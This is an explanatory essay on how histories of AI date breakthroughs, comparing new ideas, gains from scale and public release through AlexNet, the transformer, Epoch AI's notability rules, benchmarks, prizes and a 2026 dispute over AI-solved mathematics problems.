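# What counts as a breakthrough in AI: new architectures, gains from scale, and public release

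## What does it mean to call something a breakthrough in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Nearly all of today's AI rests on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following explicit rules that engineers write for the task. Histories of the field tend to move from one breakthrough to the next, and their writers use the word for at least three kinds of event: the appearance of a new idea, a large gain in performance from more computing power, and the release of a product that many people adopt. These events can happen years apart, so two careful accounts of the same technology may date its arrival differently even if they agree on every fact.

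### Models, training and the measures of progress

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. During training, a program feeds the model a passage and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed. The program then computes which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats the process with the next passage. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way.

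The error has an exact definition, the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect guessing. A loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4. (Hence the other name for the loss, log-perplexity.) Researchers measure it on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. It never reaches zero on ordinary prose, because people do not write predictably enough.

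A model's architecture consists of the calculations it performs and the connections between them. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading architecture for language modelling until the late 2010s, reads a sequence one step at a time. The transformer instead relies on self-attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content.

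Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a transformer, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Developers can increase compute by making the model bigger or training it on more text, and they have usually done both.

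Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text or code. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common in its data. Post-training then teaches the model to answer. It includes training on example replies and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and the program strengthens whatever led to those that people or automatic checks scored highly.

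Loss measures how well a model predicts, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do for anyone. Researchers can't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can add four-digit numbers, so they compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They call the best score so far on a benchmark the state of the art.

### Three tests and three dates

With these terms, we can turn the three senses of "breakthrough" into tests. An advance passes the new-idea test if it introduces a method that earlier work lacked, even if the first results are modest. It passes the scale test if loss or benchmark scores improve by a large, measured amount when training compute grows, even if the method is old. It passes the wide-use test if people outside the laboratory get the system and many of them use it.

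Language models met each of the three tests in a different year. The new idea came in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer. The gain from scale came in 2020 with GPT-3, which OpenAI built on a familiar architecture using far more training compute than its predecessors had used. Wide use came at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

The tests also require different evidence, which is partly why people who accept one test consider the others irrelevant. Showing that an idea is new requires reading the earlier literature, and almost every idea turns out to have precursors. Showing a gain from scale requires a count of operations and a score. Showing wide use requires a count of users, which doesn't indicate whether anything in the system was technically new.

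In *How to Spot High-Impact Technologies*, a letter to readers written when GPT-3 was new, the machine-learning researcher and investor Andrew Ng named three drivers of better performance: computational scaling, data scaling and algorithmic improvement. To forecast which young ideas would succeed, Ng asked whether each would do better with more data or on computers 10 or 100 times faster, and whether the data held information that current algorithms fail to extract. (If a person's DNA does not contain enough information to predict diabetes, no algorithm will find it there.) GPT-3 did well by this standard and quantum computing did badly. Ng also admitted to having expected robots that move about and handle objects to take off much sooner than they did. Ng's list only partly overlaps with the three tests. It includes data, and the lack of a separate test for data is a real gap in the three.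 It does not include wide use.

### Where the tests come from

Before AI existed, the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation, most clearly in *Business Cycles* (1939), according to the Fraser Institute's *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and Profit and Loss* (2022). An invention is a new device or piece of knowledge, while innovation means putting something new into business practice. Entrepreneurs do the innovating, and they need not have invented anything. Many inventions never become innovations. Schumpeter's examples of innovation included both Bessemer steel, which transformed heavy industry, and the Deerfoot sausage, an American brand of pork sausage. Economists usually add a third stage, diffusion, in which imitators and customers spread the innovation through the economy.

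Two of the tests fit easily into Schumpeter's scheme of invention, innovation and diffusion. A new architecture is an invention, the launch of a chatbot is an innovation, and its spread is diffusion. The scale test fits badly, because training a known design with a hundred times the compute is hardly an invention, and it is not an innovation until somebody sells the result. Schumpeter remarked that one can add as many mail coaches as one likes without ever getting a railway. People who deny that scale alone can produce a breakthrough are making much the same point. Their opponents reply that scaling up a neural network enough sometimes does produce a change in kind. Whether they are right is an empirical question that can't be answered by analogy.

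The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides inventions into two kinds. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he called a radical new idea without clear precedent a macroinvention, and the small steps that improve, adapt or cheapen an existing technique microinventions. *Bottom-up or top-down*, an article on the origins of the Industrial Revolution, argues that the famous inventors depended on hundreds of little-known artisans and engineers whose microinventions made the breakthroughs work better and break down less. Below them were thousands of workers who could build a running machine from a blueprint or scale up a model. Unlike historians of the steam engine, machine learning researchers can rerun old designs and measure whether many minor refinements have added up to more than the celebrated ideas.

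Mokyr's work also shows that if we date a breakthrough by its idea, its effects may come much later, or hardly at all. Medieval Europe produced the mechanical clock, movable type and spectacles, but Mokyr argued in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005) that it is hard to claim such inventions did much for total output. Growth was perhaps 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution, and 1.5 per cent or more afterwards. Mokyr's main explanation is that even the best craftsmen knew too little about why their techniques worked. They made iron without knowing metallurgy and dyes without knowing organic chemistry, so one invention seldom led to the next.

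Dividing inventions into large and small can also hide the cases that matter most. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, objected to the similar split between "radical" and "incremental" innovation after studying how seemingly modest changes had ruined or nearly ruined firms. Xerox had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, but when rivals brought out smaller, more reliable machines in the mid-1970s that used little new science, Xerox took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share. Henderson and Clark argue that the parts had stayed the same but the links between them had changed. In their example, for a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation and central air conditioning is a radical one. A portable fan keeps the blade, motor and controls but changes how they work together, which they call an architectural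 innovation.

Henderson and Clark use "architecture" differently from machine-learning researchers. A new neural-network architecture may connect familiar parts in a new way, as the portable fan does, or it may replace the central calculation, which Henderson and Clark would classify as a different kind of innovation. From here on, "architecture" means only the design of a neural network.

The historian David Edgerton is the strongest advocate of the wide-use test. Edgerton argued in *From innovation to use* (1999) that most English-language history of technology is really history of innovation, and that its writers confuse the two. Edgerton quotes an earlier version of this complaint from the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that historians keep asking who did a thing first and pay hardly any attention to how fast others adopted it. Steven Shapin's *How uses, not innovations, drive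 human technology*, a review of Edgerton's later book *The Shock of the Old*, reports Edgerton's view that significance and novelty rarely coincide, and that the technologies that get the most attention are often the ones that matter least in our lives.

Edgerton's argument supports the 2022 date less than it might seem to. Dating a breakthrough to a launch that drew enormous attention still emphasizes novelty, even if the evidence is user numbers. A history of AI in Edgerton's manner would look at what people rely on every day, much of which is old and dull, such as spam filters, fraud checks and search ranking. These were in wide use for years before the launch. It would also study the adoption of language models in offices and schools well after the launch, which is slower and harder to count.

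Another question is whether a breakthrough has a date at all. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, discussed it in two works from 1962, the *Science* paper "Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery" and *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. His main example is oxygen. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele prepared the gas early but published only after others had announced it. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier thought in 1775 that it was very pure air. By 1777 he had recognised it as a distinct gas, but he still believed it was a "principle of acidity" joined to caloric,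 a supposed matter of heat. Chemists gave up caloric only in the 1860s, long after oxygen had become a standard substance.

Kuhn argues that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, that somebody had by 1777 or shortly after, and that any more precise date is arbitrary. Discovering a new kind of thing requires both noticing that it exists and understanding what it is, and these can happen at different times and to different people. Samuel Schindler's *Scientific Discovery* (2015) gives what is perhaps a clearer example. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped magnetic stripes on the floor of the eastern Pacific in 1958 but ignored half of the pattern. Vine, Matthews and Morley described and explained the pattern correctly in 1963, though they had not detected it themselves.

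The three dates for language models follow a similar pattern. "Breakthrough" combines several requirements, and people met them in different years, so one can give a range of years for the breakthrough but not an exact moment. The comparison is limited because Kuhn was writing about things found in nature, whereas people build neural networks. An architecture's publication date is known to the day, and the only open question is which date to call the breakthrough. Schindler also points out that Kuhn never settled how correct a discoverer's understanding has to be. J. J. Thomson is credited with discovering the electron in 1897, though he knew nothing of its wave-like behaviour. If a breakthrough in machine learning required a sound explanation of why the method works, many accepted breakthroughs would not count until later, because researchers often find that something works years before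 they can explain why.

In the *Science* paper, Kuhn also described discoveries in which scientists know from theory what to look for. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, adds the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. Kuhn called such discoveries "an occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise", and they have a fairly clear date. Gains from scale seem partly similar, since researchers can fit a formula (a scaling law) to small models and predict the loss of a larger one before they build it. People who think a breakthrough must be surprising will tend to exclude such gains, though physicists hardly regard the Higgs as a minor result. The analogy also holds only for the loss. Researchers cannot tell from a forecast of the loss which new tasks the larger model will manage, so they may be surprised by what it can do even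 when its loss is what they predicted.

Kuhn wrote that for unexpected discoveries there are "no benchmarks to inform either the scientist or the historian" that the work is finished. Machine learning has many benchmarks, but the discovery of oxygen shows that standard tests can mislead. Priestley and Lavoisier both checked their gas with the accepted test for "the goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what remained. Chemists knew from long experience that common air left about one volume and any other gas left more. Oxygen left close to one volume, so both men concluded that they had air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and partly by accident. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained. Chemists who relied on the standard recipe had not allowed for a gas that behaved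 like oxygen.

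## Who decides which results count, and by what rules?

Historians, database staff, conference reviewers and prize committees use different tests to decide what counts as a breakthrough in machine learning. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into categories, has satisfied all of these groups, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons would exclude other results that are nearly as famous.

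### What AlexNet did, and how much of it was new

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet for the 2012 round of a yearly image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images from 1,000 categories, and each program then made five guesses about every image in a test set. The top-5 error was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong. AlexNet had an error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team reached 15.3 per cent by averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error of about 18 per cent, would still have won easily.

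AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because a filter's weights stay the same as it moves, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner also responds to one in the bottom right. The network therefore needs far fewer parameters than it would with separate weights for every position. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky split it across two graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games, and training took five or six days.

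The team trained the network with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output, layer by layer, to find how much each parameter contributed to it. They used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. In a small trial, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older, S-shaped units. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network processes an image, so that units cannot rely too heavily on one another.

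Nearly all of these ingredients were older than AlexNet:

| Ingredient | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, around 1980; Yann LeCun's LeNet, 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa's general method, 1970; David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams on neural networks, 1986 |
| Training on graphics cards | Andrew Ng and students, 2007 to 2009; Dan Cireşan and colleagues, with deep convolutional networks, 2011 |
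| ImageNet | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, 2009 |
| Rectified linear units | Vinod Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
| Dropout | Hinton's own group, a few months earlier in 2012 |

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication counts, Koch and Peterson (2024) call AlexNet "nearly identical in architecture" to LeNet. This is right about the overall design but understates the importance of the new units and dropout. The obvious difference was size, since by their figures LeNet had three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 6,000 times as many parameters. They consider training on graphics cards the key innovation because it made this growth possible, though they add that others had already used the cards to build deeper networks.

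Cireşan's group in Switzerland had won several image-recognition competitions in 2011 and 2012 with deep convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. Its best-known results were on small images, such as handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and most vision researchers did not take these as evidence about ordinary photographs. They did take ImageNet seriously. So AlexNet does badly on the new-idea test and well on the scale test. Arguably, its decisive contribution was showing the gain on a benchmark that sceptics already respected, which neither test measures. It does badly on the wide-use test, since it had almost no public users in 2012.

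### Historians and claims to priority

The account of 2012 as a turning point comes largely from researchers whose approach won. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers during the rise of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks), calls AlexNet its widely acknowledged starting point. It notes that LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later described AlexNet as the catalyst in a review article in *Nature*. Hinton was an author of AlexNet, and LeCun had designed the network it resembled. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations, so the approach soon had its own reviewers. All three had an interest in the success of deep learning, though that doesn't make their account wrong.

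*Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a sociological history by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, opens with an anonymous vision researcher's memory of the October 2012 conference where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. The researcher recalled that established researchers were stunned to see ten years of careful work discarded. Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether the models were really different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun cheerfully answered that they were exactly the same. The researcher was speaking six years later, and gave AlexNet's error as 17 per cent and its size as 100 million parameters. If those figures were misremembered, the dialogue may be inaccurate too.

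Cardon and colleagues also counted citations, and they arrived at a different date for the comeback of neural networks. They compared about 106,000 publications on neural networks with about 66,000 on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Symbolic work took the lead in the early 1960s, and neural networks regained it in the mid-1990s, long before AlexNet. Koch and Peterson, however, found that neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s and that publications about them surged in 2013. Both findings can be right because the date depends on what neural networks are compared with. Cardon and colleagues compared them with symbolic AI, whereas Koch and Peterson compared them with other ways of learning from data, such as support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the widest possible gap between them.

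There is an older dispute about why neural networks needed a comeback at all. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. If there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, no choice of weights makes it output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. When both are off, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only one is on, the output should be 1, so each weight alone must exceed t. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, which is at least as large as t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

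Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) disputes much of the usual story that the book killed research on neural networks for nearly two decades. The proofs covered perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that additional layers would overcome the most important limits, but they had no good method for training them. Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic intuitive judgement about such networks. Their arguments were also in circulation by the mid-1960s, and by the time the book came out, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to other engineering problems and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to symbolic robotics. Rosenblatt was left with few allies and died in a boating accident in 1971. Teuvo Kohonen,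 Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and others still worked on neural models of memory through the 1970s, so Koch and Peterson exaggerate when they describe the approach as dead for decades.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the "official history", in which neural networks had been proved hopeless, was partly a product of symbolic AI's victory. This story justified how the field distributed money and authority, and researchers rewrote it when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert mocked the story in *One AI or Many?* by retelling it as Snow White. In his version, an artificial sister wants to keep the research funds of "Lord DARPA" (the Pentagon's research agency) for herself, so she sends Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill her natural sister.

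Olazaran generally holds that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, and so can't explain why it ended. For perceptrons this seems too strong. The argument about two inputs isn't open to negotiation, and people had tried and failed to train deeper networks. But abandoning the whole approach on these grounds was a judgement, and funders could reasonably have made a different one. Histories written in 1975 and in 2015 would have disagreed about whether the perceptron mattered.

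Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose laboratory Cireşan worked, is the most persistent critic of the history as the winners tell it. In 2015 he published a critique of the *Nature* review, complaining that it passed over the people who came first, among them Linnainmaa for backpropagation, Fukushima for convolutional networks and Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Hinton replied to a later round of these complaints in 2020. He said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields. He did claim to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular.

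The two men agree about most of the dates. They disagree about whether credit should go to the first person to have an idea or to the person who convinced others to use it. The same disagreement comes up over networks with a hundred layers or more, which were very hard to train before 2015. In May of that year Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published Highway Networks, in which the output y of a layer with input x is

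y = T(x) × H(x) + C(x) × x

H(x) is the layer's ordinary calculation. T and C are gates, numbers the network learns to compute. They control how much of the calculation and how much of the untouched input get through. In December Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published ResNet, which uses y = H(x) + x, the same formula with both gates fixed at 1. Schmidhuber therefore regards ResNet as a special case of the earlier work, and mathematically it is. But learned gates can partly close during training and block the signal that the lower layers need, which can't happen with ResNet's plain addition. ResNet won the ImageNet contest that year, and its shortcut became standard in deep networks.

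Image generators have a similar history. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues worked out the mathematics of diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon got reasonable pictures from a closely related method in 2019, but it had many settings to tune. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues trained a network simply to predict the noise they had added to an image, and most later work started from theirs. Breakthroughs sometimes simplify a method published a year or two before, but we find such pairs by starting from the successes and looking backwards. That leaves out the simplifications that failed, so the pairs don't show how often simplifying works. They do show that a rule based on adoption will tend to favor the later paper, while one based on originality will tend to favor the earlier one.

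### Epoch AI's list of notable models

Compiling statistics requires a written rule for which results count. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, maintains a database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models and marks some of them as notable. Our World in Data and *The Economist* have used the data. A model counts as notable if it meets any one of Epoch's criteria, which have changed. The older criteria are in the *Epoch Database Guide*, whose edit history ends in February 2024.

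| Criterion | Older guide | Rules in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Performance | improves the state of the art on a recognised benchmark | state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark |
| History | historical relevance | historical significance equivalent to the other criteria |
| Use | "significant use" | over one million monthly active users |
| Training cost | no criterion | over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
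| Staff discretion | no criterion | models at least as notable as the others |

In July 2026, Epoch AI's main database page still listed the old 1,000-citation rule next to a sentence that included the new cost criterion, so anyone citing "Epoch's criteria" needs to check which ones.

AlexNet qualifies under either version. The 2017 journal reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, has roughly 75,000 citations, and the network was the state of the art by a wide margin. It would not qualify on cost, since the two gaming cards used to train it cost about a thousand dollars.

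The cost criterion matters most for what people infer from the list. If someone uses the list to ask whether notable models have become more expensive to train, the criterion partly determines the answer, because it includes some models for being expensive. Few models before the late 2010s could have qualified this way, so the criterion adds mainly recent models, all of them costly. The cost threshold also rises over time. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, a new one has to cost at least $5 million to qualify by cost alone. Raising the citation threshold also favors expensive models among recent ones, because papers take years to collect 5,000 citations. A new university model with a small budget and few users therefore has little chance of qualifying unless it sets a benchmark record.

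The same problem affects claims about who makes AI. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report, uses Epoch's data to count notable models. Its 2025 edition put industry's share for 2024 at nearly 90 per cent, up from 60 per cent the year before. Most of that shift is probably real, since the most capable models have become too expensive for universities. But the same edition found that academic institutions still produced more of the 100 most cited AI papers than any other sector. A reader who thinks breakthroughs are mainly ideas would look at the papers and get a quite different impression of where breakthroughs come from.

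I expect the distortion from cost alone to be modest, because expensive models usually qualify on other grounds too. Researchers can check this, since Epoch's guide describes a column that records which criteria each model meets.

For early work, the list again depends on the historians, because Epoch took the early models mainly from textbooks and reviews. Only 215 models are from before 2010, against more than 3,300 from later. The list also leaves out anything that is not a trained model. It includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine that Minsky built in 1951, but not the thesis in which he worked out the theory. The same rule excludes backpropagation and ImageNet, although AlexNet depended on both.

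### Benchmarks

Under both versions of Epoch's rules, a benchmark record is sufficient, and most researchers would have agreed for the past 30 years. Before that, the standard was looser. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a set of interviews with language-processing researchers, senior academics remember a small community that judged demonstrations by whether any machine had done such a thing before. One recalled that "nobody owned the first evers anymore" as the field grew.

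Koch and Peterson trace the change to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager there, needed to show that funding for speech recognition was producing results, and proposed a competition. Teams would use their programs to transcribe new recordings, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the matter. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively.

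A large jump in the best score came to mean a major innovation, and a small one ordinary progress. AlexNet was the ideal case. Koch and Peterson argue that this way of judging results then narrowed the field. After 2013, publications on neural networks soared while those on rival methods stayed flat, so the rival methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. Researchers who need a record score to publish do best to make a small change to the current record-holder. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, endorses this argument. Researchers also stopped caring about some qualities they used to measure. Papers once plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data, but later papers mostly printed tables of accuracy alone.

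*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, judges benchmarks more favourably and describes the deep learning revolution as a triumph for them. Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, and the approach worked. Statisticians would have locked the data away, since people who tune their programs against the same test for years ought to end up fitting its quirks.

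The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with the field's extraordinary speed. It is still unclear whether the methods that faded would have succeeded with comparable money and attention. Koch and Peterson say these methods could not exploit graphics cards and large datasets to the same extent, which is an ordinary reason for losing. But nobody has tested what the methods could have done with equal support, and the people who choose the benchmarks have interests of their own. Koch found in earlier work that industry and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in use.

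### Prizes

Prize committees can wait decades, but they have to name people, which affects which parts of a result they reward. The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. Krizhevsky and Sutskever did not share it, and neither did anyone who made the chips or the data.

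The 2024 Nobel prize in physics went to John Hopfield and Hinton, largely for work from the 1980s: Hopfield's network for storing and recalling patterns, and the Boltzmann machine, a network that Hinton helped to develop using ideas from statistical physics. AlexNet uses neither. Schmidhuber objected to this prize too, arguing that Shun'ichi Amari had published a learning version of Hopfield's network in 1972. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for a working system, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Nobel committee pointed out that more than two million people had used it.

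The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering most closely matches the ingredients of AlexNet. Its seven winners were Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield and LeCun for the algorithms, Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia for the hardware, and Fei-Fei Li for the ImageNet dataset. Conferences give awards much sooner, and not always for new ideas. The GPT-3 paper, for example, won a best-paper award in 2020.

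### Famous problems

The public has often judged AI by famous feats, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. In 2026 the feats were in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, after thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), a dispute over credit began at once. A few hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had released related AI-assisted work. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, and OpenAI denied having had any access to their work.

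Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to the contest itself in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the methods until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say that companies often announce AI solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They fear that the ideas will never become part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to take them up.

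More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standard for understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem from the last century, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen doesn't see it as a defect if a whole community has to work out what an AI proof means. But mathematicians spent decades on the classification proof, and the medallists worry that nobody will do the same for proofs that arrive every week.

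Machine learning had a version of this argument in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper, compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun answered that giving up methods that work just because no theory covers them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. AlexNet was one such method, with about 50 parameters per training image at a time when statistical theory favoured simple models over large ones.

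## Was the transformer a breakthrough in architecture?

The transformer is the standard example of a breakthrough by the new-idea test, although most of its parts, like AlexNet's, had appeared in earlier papers. In one careful comparison, an older design slightly outscored it when trained with the transformer's techniques. The transformer's clearest advantage was speed. It used the chips of 2017 much more efficiently than an LSTM could, so researchers could train it on more text in the same time.

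### How self-attention works

In "The cat slept because it was tired", a model has to connect "it" with "cat" to make sense of the second half. Self-attention is the calculation that makes this connection. A transformer stores each token as a vector, meaning a list of numbers (512 of them in the smaller model of 2017). A self-attention layer computes a new vector for each token in five steps:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of trained parameters, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents.
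2. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token in the passage. To get a dot product, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so similar vectors get a high score.
3. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
4. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
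5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds everything up. The sum is the token's output.

Suppose a passage has three tokens and keys have four entries. If the query is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the keys are (1, 2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output is about (7.6, 3.3), which is closest to the value of the first token.

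A computer does this for all tokens at once. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division by √d matters for training. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With 64 entries and without the division, scores of 8 or −8 would be common, and the softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes to the parameters would then hardly change the weights, so it would be hard to work out how to adjust the parameters during training. Even in the small example, leaving out the division changes the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

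The base model of 2017 runs eight such calculations, called "heads", side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices, so one can follow pronouns while another follows verbs and their objects. Self-attention ignores word order, so the model also adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each vector separately.

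### Why dropping recurrence sped up training

At each token, an LSTM computes a new summary of the text from the previous summary, so it cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. A passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. Self-attention does not depend on earlier steps in this way, so it can compare every query with every key at the same time. In a language model, no position may use the tokens it is supposed to predict, so the layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Because the full text is already known during training, the model can make all 1,000 predictions at once. After training, the transformer still generates text one token at a time.

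Self-attention also makes the distance between words matter less, because information passes from the first word to the thousandth in one step. In an LSTM, it passes through 999 updates and may fade on the way.

The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every token with every other token. For n tokens with vectors of d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer grows with n² × d, and the work in a recurrent layer grows with n × d². With vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for a document of 5,000. This mattered little for translating sentences in 2017, but it matters a great deal when a model has to read a whole book.

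### What came before

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose complaints about credit for deep learning go back many years, has a claim here as well. In March 1991, at the Technical University of Munich, he described a network that learns to change the weights of another network while the two process a sequence. He called these changeable weights fast weights, and they serve as short-term memory. In today's vocabulary, each token produces a key k and a value v, and the system updates a weight matrix W and reads from it with a query q:

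W(new) = W(old) + v kᵀ

output = W q

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a 2025 primer by Irie and Gershman, shows how close a fast-weight network is to self-attention. Without the softmax, self-attention outputs the sum of v × (k · q) over all tokens so far. The query q is the same in every term, so it can be taken out of the sum and the products v kᵀ added up beforehand. That running total is the fast-weight matrix W, so a transformer without softmax and a fast-weight network give identical outputs. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had already pointed out the link in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Two of them have a stake in the 1991 work, but anyone can check the algebra.

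The softmax is an important difference, however. Irie and Gershman describe it as a powerful retrieval function that can pick one item out of a large memory, and they report that transformers with simple linear attention perform much worse than ordinary ones. The ideas also predate 1991. W is the same kind of memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972, and the algebraic step dates from a 1964 paper on perceptrons.

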